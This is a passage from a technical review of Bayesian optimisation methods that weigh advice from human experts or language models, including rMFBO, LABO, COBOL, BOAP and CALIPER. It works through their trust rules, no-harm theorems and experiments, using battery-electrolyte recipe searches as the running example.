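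4. It then checks the relevance condition: a question must provide at least $c_2$ of information about the best value per unit of cost. If the joint search wants a test, this condition doesn't apply.
5. If the conditions hold, the laboratory makes the joint search's query. The cautious search receives a pseudo-observation, which is the joint model's prediction for the recipe it wanted to test, and treats it as a test result.
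6. If a condition fails, the laboratory tests the cautious search's recipe, and both models learn from the result.

Suppose the cautious search selects a recipe that the joint model predicts will last 500 cycles, give or take a few. A week of testing would add little, so the software enters 500 as the result and asks the chemist about something more useful. If the prediction is uncertain, the laboratory tests the recipe. The method also reserves one test for the end, because the best recipe's result might otherwise be only a pseudo-observation.

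The variance threshold depends on the error $\varepsilon$ that the user will tolerate in a pseudo-observation and the probability $q$ of staying within it:

$$c_1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{-2\ln(1-q)}}$$

This comes from a bound on the tails of the normal distribution. If the objective runs from 0 to 1 and the user tolerates an error of 0.1 with 90 per cent probability, the denominator is $\sqrt{-2\ln 0.1} = 2.15$, so $c_1$ is about 0.05. If the worst and best electrolytes differ by 1,000 cycles, the tolerated error is 100 cycles and the joint model's standard deviation must be below about 47 cycles. The experiments used a looser threshold of 0.1, which at the same probability corresponds to an error of 0.21, about a fifth of the objective's range.

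The relevance threshold was also 0.1, about 15 per cent of the maximum information a single query would normally give. This condition was essential, because with $c_2$ at zero and a positive $c_1$, rMFBO soon behaved like the standard method, whether or not the source was relevant. One likely reason is that a variance threshold set as a share of the objective's range is easy to meet when most designs have similar values, since the model's standard deviation is then small before the model has learned much.

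The relevance condition could fail with a human expert because it divides by the cost, and a question costs so little compared with a test that almost any answer would count as relevant. The lowest cost that Mikkola and colleagues tried was 0.1. A laboratory could instead base the cost on how many questions the chemist is willing to answer. If the chemist will answer 150 questions during a search with 30 tests, each question costs 30/150 = 0.2 of a test.

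### How the remedy performed

On the Hartmann function with the irrelevant source, rMFBO sent 9 per cent of its queries to the source and stayed close to plain Bayesian optimisation. Mikkola and colleagues ran three more problems with a single source, again with 100 repetitions each. They combined rMFBO with max-value entropy search and GIBBON, which both choose queries expected to give information about the best value. On the two-input problems they also combined it with the knowledge gradient, which chooses queries expected to improve the final recommendation.

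| Objective | Auxiliary source | Cost | Result of rMFBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currin function, 2 inputs | The objective with its sign reversed | 0.1 | Needed a smaller budget than the standard methods, but was about level with the knowledge gradient |
| Rosenbrock function, 2 inputs | The objective plus a large sine wave | 0.2 | Better than the standard methods, level with plain Bayesian optimisation |
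| Tuning a prediction model, 5 inputs | The same model with 10 decision trees instead of 100 | 0.1 | Faster than plain Bayesian optimisation with entropy search, overtaken by the standard method with GIBBON |

The reversed Currin function is like a chemist whose theory is exactly backwards. A model that allowed $\rho = -1$ could have used it as a perfect guide, but the joint models in these tests can't represent a negative relation, so rMFBO could at best limit the damage.

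In the next experiment, the search could query any of three sources, each at 0.2 times the cost of a test. Two were altered versions of the Hartmann function, and the third was the Rosenbrock function. The table shows where the queries went.

| Query | Entropy search: standard | Entropy search: rMFBO | GIBBON: standard | GIBBON: rMFBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 31% | 81% | 17% | 83% |
| Closer version | 29% | 16% | 43% | 16% |
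| Less close version | 24% | 2% | 9% | 1% |
| Unrelated function | 16% | 1% | 31% | 0% |

rMFBO lowered regret for both acquisition functions. On a similar problem with the two-input Branin function, rMFBO was clearly better only with GIBBON. The standard entropy search had already sent half its queries to the good source on that problem, so rMFBO had less room to improve it.

rMFBO uses even an excellent source sparingly. The formula in the paper's appendix implies that the altered copy in the original Hartmann experiment differs from the objective by at most 0.08, while the objective's values span more than 3. A search given this bound would make nearly all its early queries to the copy, since each uses only a fifth as much of the budget as a query to the objective. rMFBO made only 14 per cent of its queries to the copy. The tuning problem also had a very good source, and rMFBO with GIBBON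 led in the first half of the budget but then fell behind the standard method.

Mikkola and colleagues present rMFBO as a way to include human experts, but none of these tests involved one. The searches also started with a lot of data. With six inputs, each search began with 30 evaluations of the objective and 24 of each auxiliary source. A battery laboratory may only be able to run 30 experiments in total.

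### What the no-harm theorem guarantees

The theorem compares rMFBO with plain Bayesian optimisation on a budget of $T$ tests and allows rMFBO one extra test. With probability close to $q$, the simple regrets satisfy

$$S_{\text{rMFBO}} \le S_{\text{plain}} + \varepsilon\,\max\{T\,\hat M_T\,d^{\,T+1},\; 2\}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\hat M_T$, which is at least 1, measures how strongly the next choice reacts to small changes in the data. Xu and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee for accept-or-reject labels.

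The proof tracks how the two searches diverge. Each pseudo-observation may be wrong by $\varepsilon$, which slightly shifts the cautious search's next choice. That choice gives a slightly different result, which shifts the choice after it, and the bound multiplies these shifts together.

The bound on the extra regret therefore grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With two inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound after two tests is at least 0.1 × 2 × 2³ = 1.6, more than the objective's entire range. For five ingredients and 30 tests, keeping the extra regret below 0.1 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about $7 \times 10^{-25}$. The threshold $c_1$ would then be so small that the laboratory would almost never consult the chemist. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is useful only in the first rounds. They argue that the real loss should be smaller, because the bound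 assumes that the software accepts every proposal from the joint search.

Even in the first rounds, the theorem is weaker than the paper suggests. Mikkola and colleagues describe a threshold of 0.05 as guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 with 90 per cent probability, but the bound is never below $2\varepsilon$, or 0.2. The proof also gives each pseudo-observation a 90 per cent chance of being accurate enough, then uses the same figure as the probability that all of them are. An easy repair is to allow each of 30 pseudo-observations a failure rate of 1 in 300, which keeps them all within 0.1 with 90 per cent probability and lowers $c_1$ to about 0.03.

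The theorem's assumptions matter more for a laboratory. The objective and the auxiliary sources must be a draw from one joint Gaussian process, and the search must use its exact covariance. The functions must also be smooth, and the acquisition function must have a well-defined peak. We don't know how an unreliable expert relates to the objective, so assuming a known covariance removes much of the problem. If the joint model overestimates the correlation, its standard deviation is too small, the variance condition passes when it shouldn't, and the pseudo-observations can be wrong by far more than $\varepsilon$.

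A method that is guaranteed to do no harm may still bring no benefit. *Robust Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Deep Kernel and Partition* criticises earlier methods with theoretical backing because they either give no reason to expect an improvement over a single-source search or rely on strong assumptions about how the sources relate.

### When the expert knows only part of the space

A single $\rho$ for all recipes describes most chemists poorly. Suppose the chemist's predictions are exactly right for carbonate solvents and unrelated to the results for ionic liquids. If the laboratory has tested equally many of each and the predictions vary equally in both groups, the best-fitting $\rho$ is about 0.5. The model then gives the chemist's predictions too little weight for carbonates and too much for ionic liquids. With enough tests, $\delta$ can correct this, but the purpose of consulting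 the expert was to avoid needing those tests.

In *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Information Sources of Input-dependent Fidelity*, Fan, Yoon and colleagues (2024) model each source's noise as a function of the design, learned from data. They combine this model with a new acquisition function, prove that the regret bound grows more slowly than the number of queries, and report better results than existing methods on synthetic and real data. The method is better suited to a chemist whose answers about ionic liquids are erratic than to one whose answers about them are consistently biased, because a noise term can reduce the weight given to those answers but can't correct the error.

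*On the Effects of Heterogeneous Errors on Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes a method that uses a biased source only in regions where it correlates with the objective. In one of its tests, the most expensive auxiliary source was the least accurate, so a more expensive source is not always better. *MF-SCBO* (2026), a method for searches with many inputs and constraints, leaves to future work the case where different sources are more accurate in different regions.

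### A language model as the cheap source

*LABO* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chemist with a language model. The language model first proposes three recipes for the laboratory to test and predicts the results of 50 others spread across the space. LABO then fits the discrepancy model, estimating $\rho$ by least squares from the recipes that have both a prediction and a test result.

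In each round, the upper confidence bound selects two candidates and the language model predicts their values. To decide whether a candidate also needs a real experiment, LABO calculates how much of the uncertainty about it comes from the difference:

$$p_\Delta(x) = \frac{\sigma_\delta^2(x)}{\rho^2\sigma_s^2(x) + \sigma_\delta^2(x)}$$

If this share is above 0.75, the laboratory runs the experiment. Otherwise, LABO adds only the prediction to its data. For example, if both terms in the denominator are 1, the share is 0.5 and LABO adds only the prediction. The prediction reduces the uncertainty about $s$, say from 1 to 0.2, which raises the share to 0.83. If the search selects the same recipe again, the laboratory tests it. When $\rho$ is zero, the share is always 1, so the laboratory tests every candidate.

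However, the paper's formula for $\rho$ has no constant term, so it can make an irrelevant source look informative. If the test results average 5 and the predictions are random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 10, the formula gives a $\rho$ of about 0.75 instead of 0. Subtracting the averages first avoids this. In the published algorithm, the language model is also given the results of the starting experiments before it predicts the outcomes of those same recipes. It is safer to collect the predictions before sharing the results, as with a chemist.

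Chen and colleagues compared LABO with plain Bayesian optimisation and three other methods that use language models. The six main problems included gas-separating materials, solar-cell blends, a flow-battery electrolyte and the ingredients of a healthy sandwich. LABO had the best average results over five runs on all six. On the gas-separation problem, it needed 8 experiments and 164 predictions to match what plain Bayesian optimisation achieved with 60 experiments. At an assumed $100 per experiment and $1 per prediction, that comes to $964 instead of $6,000. On a superconductor problem with 86 inputs, LABO reached an average critical temperature of 91, compared with 58 for plain Bayesian optimisation and 80 for the best of the other methods.

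LABO still won when plain Bayesian optimisation started from the same recipes, so better starting recipes do not explain all of its advantage. The predictions were also informative. For the flow battery, their correlation with the measured values was 0.81, and when Chen and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, the search was slower and ended with a worse result. That replacement tests how the method handles noise, but consistent errors from a language model might be harder to detect. The data behind the main problems also came from papers published between 2017 and 2024, so the model's training data may have included some of the answers, which would not help a laboratory working on a new class of material.

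The threshold of 0.75 gave the best final results on both problems where Chen and colleagues varied it, but the differences from neighbouring values were within the variation between runs. The threshold did affect how much LABO relied on the language model. On the gas-separation problem, raising it from 0.60 to 0.85 increased the number of predictions per experiment from 1.5 to 5.3.

LABO also has a regret theorem. Its proof assumes that the predictions and the objective follow the discrepancy model with a fixed $\rho$, although Chen and colleagues write that the theorem places no structural assumptions on the language model. The proof also has a gap, because it covers rounds without an experiment using an argument that assumes an experiment in every round. The 0.75 rule can close this gap. In rounds without an experiment, the difference accounts for at most three quarters of the variance,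 so the total standard deviation is at most $2|\rho|\sigma_s$, which shrinks as predictions accumulate.

The repaired theorem still bounds cumulative regret over all rounds, including those without a laboratory test. Average regret could therefore be low because the search selected an excellent recipe but never tested it. LABO returns the best recipe it tested, which may be worse. Reserving a final test, as rMFBO does, would help.

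### Asking where the cheap source is wrong

Some experts can't predict a cell's performance but know what a simulation leaves out. Han and colleagues use this knowledge to model the difference between their auxiliary source and their objective. The auxiliary source is a rough battery simulation that ignores how ions spread through the electrolyte, and the objective is the energy density computed by a detailed simulation. An expert describes the missing physics in words, for example by saying that it matters more in thick electrodes with few pores.

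A language model reads the description and compares pairs of designs. For each pair it judges which design needs the more positive correction to the rough simulation, or abstains. A Gaussian process turns the answers into a function $h(x)$ that gives the likely shape of the error, and the model becomes

$$f(x) = \rho_1\,s(x) + \rho_2\,h(x) + \delta(x)$$

The detailed simulations determine the size and sign of $\rho_2$. If the language model gets every comparison backwards, $\rho_2$ changes sign and the predictions stay the same. If it abstains every time, $h$ is zero and the model reduces to the standard discrepancy model. A description that is right about some designs and wrong about others is harder to correct, because no single value of $\rho_2$ works for all of them.

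The language model was given 24 questions before the search began. It abstained on 11 and answered the other 13 correctly. On this seven-input problem, the method reduced the area under the regret curve by 61 per cent compared with standard multi-fidelity optimisation. Han and colleagues then combined four descriptions of varying quality with four language models. The description accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in performance between these combinations, and the language model for about 2 per cent.

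## Setting trust from the data and limiting the harm

A fading schedule reduces a chemist's influence at the same speed whether the advice is good or bad. COBOL, Xu and colleagues' method, instead uses the test results to decide each round whether the laboratory may follow the advice. The chemist only has to say whether a proposed recipe is worth testing.

### From labels to a belief

COBOL treats each label as a random answer that depends on a hidden function $h(x)$, the chemist's reluctance to test recipe $x$:

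$$P(\text{reject } x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h(x)}}$$

A chemist rejects the recipe 50 per cent of the time at a reluctance of 0, 95 per cent at 3 and 5 per cent at −3. The simulated expert described earlier fits this model with $h(x) = -a\,q(x)$, where $q$ is the rescaled objective and $a$ is the expert's accuracy. The accuracy is positive for a helpful expert, zero for a random one and negative for a misleading one. The expert accepts the best design 99.8 per cent of the time when $a = 2$ and 0.2 per cent of the time when $a = -2$.

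The software keeps every sufficiently smooth estimate of $h$ that explains the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. This gives a range from $h_{\text{low}}(x)$ to $h_{\text{high}}(x)$ for each recipe. Suppose the chemist rejects eight out of ten almost identical recipes, and the software tolerates a loss of 2 in log-likelihood. The probability of rejection could then be anywhere from 49 to 97 per cent. The search uses $h_{\text{low}}$, so it leans towards treating a recipe as acceptable when the chemist has labelled few similar ones.

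### How a round works

Let $U(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$ and $L(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$ be the surrogate's upper and lower bounds. For an objective to be maximised, each round goes as follows.

1. The software finds the plain candidate $x_u$, which has the highest upper bound.
2. It finds the guided candidate $x_c$, which maximises $U(x) - \lambda\,h_{\text{low}}(x)$.
3. In the value check, it compares $U(x_c)$ with the highest lower bound of any recipe. If $U(x_c)$ is smaller, the guided candidate is almost certainly worse than some other recipe, and it fails.
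4. In the uncertainty check, it requires $\sigma(x_u) \le \eta\,\sigma(x_c)$, with $\eta = 3$ by default. A guided candidate fails if the laboratory would learn too little from testing it.
5. If either check fails, the laboratory tests the plain candidate and doesn't ask the chemist.
6. If both pass and the range for $h(x_c)$ is wider than 0.1, the chemist labels the guided candidate. The laboratory tests it if the chemist accepts. After a rejection, the software adds the label to its data and starts a new round without a test.
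7. If both pass and the range is narrower than that, the laboratory tests the guided candidate without asking.

Suppose the plain candidate is design B from the start of this report, with mean 4 and standard deviation 3. The multiplier $\beta$ is 2, and the highest lower bound is 4, from a tested recipe.

| Guided candidate | Mean, s.d. | Upper bound (at least 4 to pass) | 3 × s.d. (at least 3 to pass) | What happens |
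|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0, 1.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | The chemist labels A |
| C | 5.0, 0.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 | The laboratory tests B |
| D | 1.0, 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | The laboratory tests B |

After choosing a guided candidate, the software updates the weight on the chemist's belief:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \zeta\,h_{\text{low}}(x_c)\}$$

Here $\zeta$ is a step size. The weight rises when the software predicts that the chemist will reject the guided candidate, and this moves later candidates towards recipes the chemist would accept. The update doesn't use the test results, so it can't detect when the chemist is wrong, and only the two checks protect the search from bad advice. A chemist with a backwards theory may even gain influence, because the surrogate favours good recipes, the software predicts that the chemist will reject them, and the weight rises.

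The checks are good at preventing the same mistake twice. In the surrogate used earlier, with a prior mean of 3, a prior variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, an untested recipe unlike any other has an upper bound of 7. If the laboratory tests it and it scores 1, its upper bound drops to 3.2. This is below the lower bound of 3.6 for a cell that scored 6, so the failed recipe no longer passes the value check.

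The checks are less likely to stop new mistakes. A recipe unlike any the laboratory has tested has the largest possible standard deviation, so it always passes the uncertainty check. It also passes the value check until some recipe has a lower bound above 7. A chemist who keeps recommending new kinds of poor recipe can waste a week on each one, and with five ingredients there may be enough kinds to fill all 30 tests.

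COBOL also collects little evidence about the chemist's rejections. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) distinguishes two error rates for anyone who judges candidates, one for accepting bad candidates and one for rejecting good ones. The rates can be very different. In an experiment it describes, GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans but rejected only 1 of 55 valid ones. COBOL tests a recipe after the chemist accepts it, but tests a rejected recipe only if the search selects it again. A laboratory can get some of the missing evidence with little extra work by asking the chemist to label the plain candidates too, just before it tests them.

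### What the regret guarantee covers

Xu and colleagues prove that COBOL's cumulative regret after $n$ tests grows no faster than $\gamma_n\sqrt{n}$, where $\gamma_n$ measures how much $n$ tests can reveal about the objective. The same rate holds for the plain search, and nothing in it depends on the chemist. The proof is short. If the surrogate's bounds are correct, the best possible value is at most $U(x_u)$, so

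$$f(x^*) - f(x_c) \le U(x_u) - U(x_c) + 2\beta\sigma(x_c)$$

The value check limits the difference between the two upper bounds to $2\beta\sigma(x_u)$, which is at most $2\beta\eta\,\sigma(x_c)$ by the uncertainty check. The shortfall of a guided test is therefore at most $2\beta(1+\eta)\,\sigma(x_c)$, compared with $2\beta\sigma(x_u)$ for a plain test.

So the bound with a bad expert can be $1 + \eta$ times the bound for the plain search, which is four times at the default $\eta = 3$. Xu and colleagues give this factor as $(2+\eta)/4$, or 1.25 at the default. That can't be right, because at $\eta = 1$ the factor would be 0.75, and consulting a bad expert would improve the guarantee. The sum in their proof gives $2+\eta$, and a slightly more careful sum gives $1+\eta$.

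A factor of four doesn't change the rate at which the bound falls, but it could make a laboratory's search much longer. If the average shortfall falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tests, a bound four times as high needs 16 times as many tests to reach the same level, or 480 weeks instead of 30. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't rule out a 30-week search going badly because of the chemist's feedback. The theorem also assumes a known kernel and a known limit on the objective's norm, while the software in the experiments estimated the kernel from the data.

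This is still a stronger guarantee than most methods provide, because COBOL's bound holds after any number of tests. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* uses "no-harm" for the eventual effect of a fading schedule, and the extra regret in Mikkola and colleagues' rMFBO bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

The proof also does not depend on how the software finds the guided candidate. As long as the two checks stay in place, the bound holds even if the candidate comes from a language model, a random number generator or a chemist who changes their mind every week. Xu and colleagues tried replacing the guided candidate with a recipe drawn directly from the expert's belief. The search did worse, especially in later rounds, because the draw did not use what the surrogate had learned.

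### How many labels the chemist has to give

The other theorem, which Xu and colleagues call the handover guarantee, is that the number of labels grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the software eventually almost stops asking for them. For the smooth kernel defined at the start of this report, the bound is a constant times $(\log T)^{3(d+1)}$, where $T$ counts all rounds, including those that end in a rejection, and $d$ is the number of inputs. With five ingredients, the power is 18. Without the constant, the bound exceeds $T$ until $T$ reaches about $10^{34}$, so it doesn't limit the number of labels in any real search.

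There is a further problem with the range for $h$. The proof keeps every function whose log-likelihood is within a certain distance of the best one, and after $n$ labels this distance is at least

$$\sqrt{32\,n\,B^2\,\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\delta}}$$

Here $B$ limits the size of $h$ and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error. After $n$ labels, the log-likelihoods of two permitted functions can differ by at most $nB$. At 95 per cent confidence, the chemist would have to give about 510 labels before any function could be ruled out. Until then, $h_{\text{low}}$ is the same for every recipe, so the guided candidate matches the plain one, and the software proposes it again if the chemist rejects it.

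The software in the experiments avoided this by using the labels it received to tune $B$ and the distance. That makes the method usable, but the label theorem doesn't cover the tuned version, and it also assumes that the chemist's belief stays fixed. A laboratory should set its own limit, for example by testing the plain candidate after five rejections in a row. This doesn't weaken the regret guarantee, because the proof allows a plain test in any round.

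### The simulated experts

Xu and colleagues tested expert accuracies from −2 to 2 on the Ackley function, a standard test problem, with four inputs. They ran each search ten times, starting with three random designs and ten labels. With accuracies of 1 and 2, COBOL had lower simple and cumulative regret than the plain search, and the more accurate expert helped more. With accuracies of 0, −1 and −2, COBOL converged at about the same rate as the plain search, which is much better than the factor of four in the bound.

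The number of labels levelled off during these searches. The software may have learned the expert's belief well enough to stop requesting labels, but labelling also stops when guided candidates keep failing the checks. Changing $\eta$, the starting weight or the label threshold usually shifted the results by less than the standard error, but a starting weight of zero did worse than a weight of 1 or 2.

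On five other test functions with an accuracy of 1, COBOL beat random sampling, the plain search and designs drawn from the expert's belief. Those designs always beat random sampling, but they didn't always beat the plain search. On the Rosenbrock function, the expert could almost point to the optimum, and COBOL was only slightly better than following the expert.

### The battery study

The main evidence from people is the battery study described earlier, in which Xu and colleagues compared COBOL with three earlier methods that rely on the expert to different degrees. The method that relies on the expert most lets them override the search whenever they dislike its proposal. CoExBO ranks second, and the method that relies on the expert least alternates between the expert's choice and the plain candidate.

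| Problems | The specialists' own choices | COBOL | The earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard electrolyte, and a variant with one new solvent | Better than the plain search on the variant | Best on both problems | Behind COBOL |
| Polymer composite and ionic liquid | Worse than random sampling | Level with the plain search | The two more trusting methods struggled, and the alternating method matched the plain search |

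No fixed level of trust did well on all four problems. The alternating method was safe on the new materials but too cautious on the familiar ones, where the specialists knew something useful. COBOL used the same settings on all four problems.

However, the specialists didn't take part in the searches. Before seeing any results, each of them labelled 50 random recipes for each problem. Xu and colleagues fitted COBOL's model of $h$ to these labels and used the fitted model to answer during optimisation. This let them compare several methods without tiring the four specialists, but it made the test easier for COBOL, because the answers came from the kind of smooth, fixed belief that COBOL assumes. A real specialist might get tired, change their standards after a surprising result, or reject a recipe for a reason that 50 labels don't reveal.

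The study also can't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that accept-or-reject labels are the best form of feedback. They base it on COBOL's lead over methods that use comparisons or exact recipes, but those methods also differ in how they choose tests and set trust. The simulated specialists were also derived from accept-or-reject labels, which favours a method that uses them. Testing the claim would require running COBOL's two checks with each form of feedback and with people who give it directly.

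### Can a method guarantee both speed and safety?

COBOL has no theorem showing that a good expert makes the search faster. Xu and colleagues argue that a method may be unable to guarantee this and also protect against a bad expert. They write that a method beats another on some problems by exploiting an assumption, and does worse when that assumption is false. They add that the plain search already comes close to the best regret rate any method can achieve.

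They also give an example in which even a helpful expert can't improve the long-run rate. Suppose the chemist can recognise every recipe within 50 cycles of the best but can't rank the recipes inside that group. The advice saves time at the start, but the laboratory then has to search the group by itself.

The example is correct, but a laboratory with 30 tests wants to save ten of them regardless of the long-run rate. The argument from the best possible rate is weaker, because those limits apply to a search that has only test results, and a chemist's labels can contain information that the results don't.

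A laboratory can get some speed and some safety by running two separate searches, one led by the chemist and one plain, and taking the best recipe from either. The plain search goes first in each cycle. For example, the plain search alone might need 30 tests to reach a target, while a good chemist alone might need five.

| Tests led by the chemist | Tests needed with a good chemist | Tests needed with a useless chemist |
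|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Every fifth | 25 | 37 |
| Every second | 10 | 59 |
| All | 5 | No guarantee |

Alternating between the two searches takes at most twice as long as using the better one alone, and the laboratory doesn't need to know which is better. This assumes the tests have no noise. If they do, the laboratory may need extra tests to identify the best recipe.

No method can use the advice without risking a loss. Suppose one test remains, and the chemist persuades the laboratory to test a different recipe from the one the plain search would have chosen. Unless earlier results rule it out, the plain search's choice could have been the best recipe. So Xu and colleagues are right if safety means doing at least as well as the plain search after every test. But their own theorem doesn't guarantee that. Its bound can be up to four times as high as the plain search's, and it guarantees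 no speed-up.

Xu and colleagues also offer a variant, COBOHL, for experts known to be helpful. It considers only recipes that the chemist might accept, and asks for labels until the range for $h$ is narrow before it runs a test. If the chemist would accept the best recipe, the regret bound depends on how much there is to learn inside the accepted region instead of the whole space. The bound can shrink by less than the region's volume does, so Xu and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that it shrinks in proportion. For example, if the chemist knows the exact salt concentration, the accepted region has no volume, but the laboratory still has to find the right amounts of the other four ingredients. If the chemist would reject the best recipe, COBOHL can miss it.

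### Choosing between a model with the expert and one without

*Enhanced Bayesian Optimization via Preferential Modeling of Abstract Properties* (A V, Shilton and colleagues, 2024) presents BOAP, a method that uses two competing surrogates. The expert compares designs on properties that matter for the objective but are hard to measure. For a two-plate spacecraft shield, an engineer might say which design's front plate breaks up debris better and which one's rear plate absorbs the fragments better.

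A separate Gaussian process learns each property from the comparisons. Two surrogates model the objective, one with these predicted properties as extra inputs and one with only the original inputs. In every round, the software calculates each surrogate's predictive likelihood, a measure of how well its predictions fit the results. It then draws a plausible objective from the surrogate with the higher likelihood and tests the design that maximises it.

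The surrogate with the extra inputs gives less weight to a property when the comparisons leave it uncertain, by making the length-scale for that property proportional to the uncertainty. If two recipes differ by 0.3 in a predicted property that runs from 0 to 1, a length-scale of 0.1 multiplies their covariance by 0.01, while a length-scale of 1 multiplies it by 0.96.

A consistent but mistaken chemist leaves little uncertainty, so the mistake has a strong effect. The software limits the length-scale to twice the normalised standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.05 allows a length-scale of at most 0.1. The surrogate then has to treat the two recipes as almost unrelated, even when they perform the same. The search can still recover from the mistake by using the surrogate that leaves out the expert's feedback.

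Choosing one surrogate outright can be unstable when there are few results. Suppose two surrogates, one with the expert's input and one without, have each predicted five results with a standard deviation of 1. The one with the expert's input was off by 0.5 four times and by 2.5 once, while the other was off by 1.1 every time. The surrogate without the expert's input has the higher likelihood, although its prediction was worse four times out of five. The difference is small enough that an average weighted by likelihood, starting from equal weights, would still give the other surrogate 35 per cent of the weight. A good fit to past results also doesn't guarantee good predictions in the untested regions where the next recipe may lie.

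A V and colleagues discuss convergence but don't prove a no-harm guarantee. In general, the surrogate that is harder to learn determines their regret bound, so irrelevant properties can make the bound worse. To obtain the better of the two rates, they assume that predictive likelihood measures fit accurately and eventually favours the surrogate that is easier to learn, which is most of what a laboratory would want them to prove.

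BOAP clearly beat two plain searches on three test functions and two battery-manufacturing problems, with ten runs of each. The simulated experts were very well informed, however. For the three-input Rosenbrock function, the two "abstract properties" were

$$\omega_1 = (x_3 - x_2^2)^2 + (x_2 - x_1^2)^2, \qquad \omega_2 = (x_2 - 1)^2 + (x_1 - 1)^2$$

and the objective is exactly $100\,\omega_1 + \omega_2$. An expert who ranks designs correctly on both properties has almost given the answer away.

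In the battery problems, the comparisons came from published measurements. One search maximised the active surface of a pressed electrode, using comparisons of its porosity and of how winding the paths through its pores were. The other maximised the share of capacity a cell keeps between its 5th and 50th cycles, using comparisons of anode thickness and active mass. The plain searches ran without these measurements. These experiments show what accurate extra information can add, but they don't test the selection rule against a wrong expert.

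### Separate trust for each objective

A chemist may predict conductivity well but stability poorly. *CALIPER* (Chen, Ban and Fu, 2026) addresses this problem for language models in searches with two objectives. A language model plays several roles, such as solubility specialist and drug-likeness specialist. In each role, it scores every candidate molecule on both objectives and states its confidence before the search starts. Samani and Atkeson found that there are still few studies of how to adjust reliance on a language model based on its track record.

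CALIPER keeps a separate reputation for each role on each objective. After a test, it divides the role's prediction error by a typical spread of results to get $\epsilon$, and pays a reward of

$$0.5 - 0.5\,\epsilon^2$$

with a minimum of −2. A perfect prediction earns 0.5 and an error of one spread earns nothing. The software then turns the reputations into weights. If two roles start level and state full confidence, one perfect prediction and one very bad one make the better role's weight about eight times the other's. That is a large change after a single test. The reward also depends on the size of the error and not on the ranking, so a role that scores every molecule 0.3 too low loses reputation even though it ranks them perfectly.

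The surrogate for that objective uses the weighted average of the scores as its prior mean and learns from the tests how the objective differs from that mean. Advice can therefore change the surrogate's predictions but not reduce its uncertainty.

A gate then decides how much of this average to use. For each objective, it compares three options:

- use the scores and ignore the stated confidence
- use the scores and weight them by confidence
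- drop the scores

The software mixes the options according to how well a Gaussian process explains the results so far under each one. The mix starts close to the option that ignores the language model's stated confidence. This caution is sensible because, on a solubility dataset, the model's errors tended to be larger when it stated more confidence.

Chen, Ban and Fu tested the reputation system by itself on simulated experts. The scores are hypervolumes, which measure the area covered by the best trade-offs between the two objectives, so higher is better.

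| Simulated experts | Reputation system | Fixed trust | No expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All useful | 0.481 | 0.479 | 0.436 |
| Each good at one objective | 0.479 | 0.466 | 0.436 |
| Noisy | 0.472 | 0.425 | 0.436 |
| All misleading | 0.426 | 0.392 | 0.436 |

When all the experts were misleading, the reputation system avoided 78 per cent of the loss that fixed trust caused, but it still did worse than a search without experts. A laboratory might accept the remaining loss, since the gain from useful experts was more than four times as large.

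The results on real molecules were less clear. All the searches used the same acquisition function, with five runs each. On solubility, CALIPER scored 0.725 against 0.716 without the language model, and on lipophilicity, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, it scored 0.931 against 0.929. Both differences are smaller than the standard errors. On hydration energy, the search without the language model found the best trade-offs in the pool of 100 molecules, so CALIPER could only match it. Trusting the language model by a fixed amount lowered that score by 8 per cent.

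The gate helped little in a larger lipophilicity search, where the language model scored most molecules too low. CALIPER ended at 0.940, compared with 0.945 for the plain search and 0.939 for fixed trust. Two other language models had larger errors on the same objective. A different mix of roles raised CALIPER's result to 0.946, so the quality of the scores mattered more here than the gate.

One reason may be that the gate averages the evidence over the tests instead of adding it up. Suppose dropping the scores explains each result better, by 0.5 on the log scale, than either of the two other options. After 30 tests, an ordinary Bayesian comparison would favour dropping them by about three million to one. CALIPER's formula gives that option a weight of only 41 per cent, and even unlimited testing would raise it to no more than 44 per cent. The gate therefore keeps using most of a set of scores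 that the evidence has discredited. Adding up the evidence would let the gate close, but a few unlucky early results could then make it reject good scores too soon.

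## Training an optimiser in advance to judge its expert

COBOL, BOAP and CALIPER use hand-written rules to decide from test results how much to trust the expert. In-context optimisation can learn such a rule instead. Researchers simulate millions of searches, some with a good expert and some with a bad one, and train a neural network to find good designs in all of them. The network then takes the history of a new search and picks the next test, with no further training. *PABBO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general idea, called amortisation, as training a model on many tasks so that it can use what they have in common to predict quickly on similar ones.

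### From predicting functions to running searches

Early versions replaced only the surrogate. In *PFNs4BO*, Müller, Feurer and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict a random function's value at a hidden point from its values at other points. After enough examples, its predictions closely matched those of the exact Gaussian process formulas. In 1,000 simulated searches with two inputs, using the network instead of an ordinary Gaussian process led to a better design 154 times, a worse one 144 times and an equally good one 702 times.

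Their network also accepts advice. The user names an interval $I$ that should contain the optimum and a confidence $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and the network assumes that the objective comes from this mixture:

$$p(D \mid \rho, I) = \rho\,p(D \mid \text{optimum in } I) + (1-\rho)\,p(D)$$

Here $p(D)$ is the distribution of data without advice. If the interval covers a tenth of the range and the confidence is 0.5, the probability that the optimum lies in the interval is about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The advice clearly helped in tuning large neural networks, but Müller and colleagues had based it on the known optima of the test problems. Because the user sets $\rho$, an overconfident chemist also gets too much influence.

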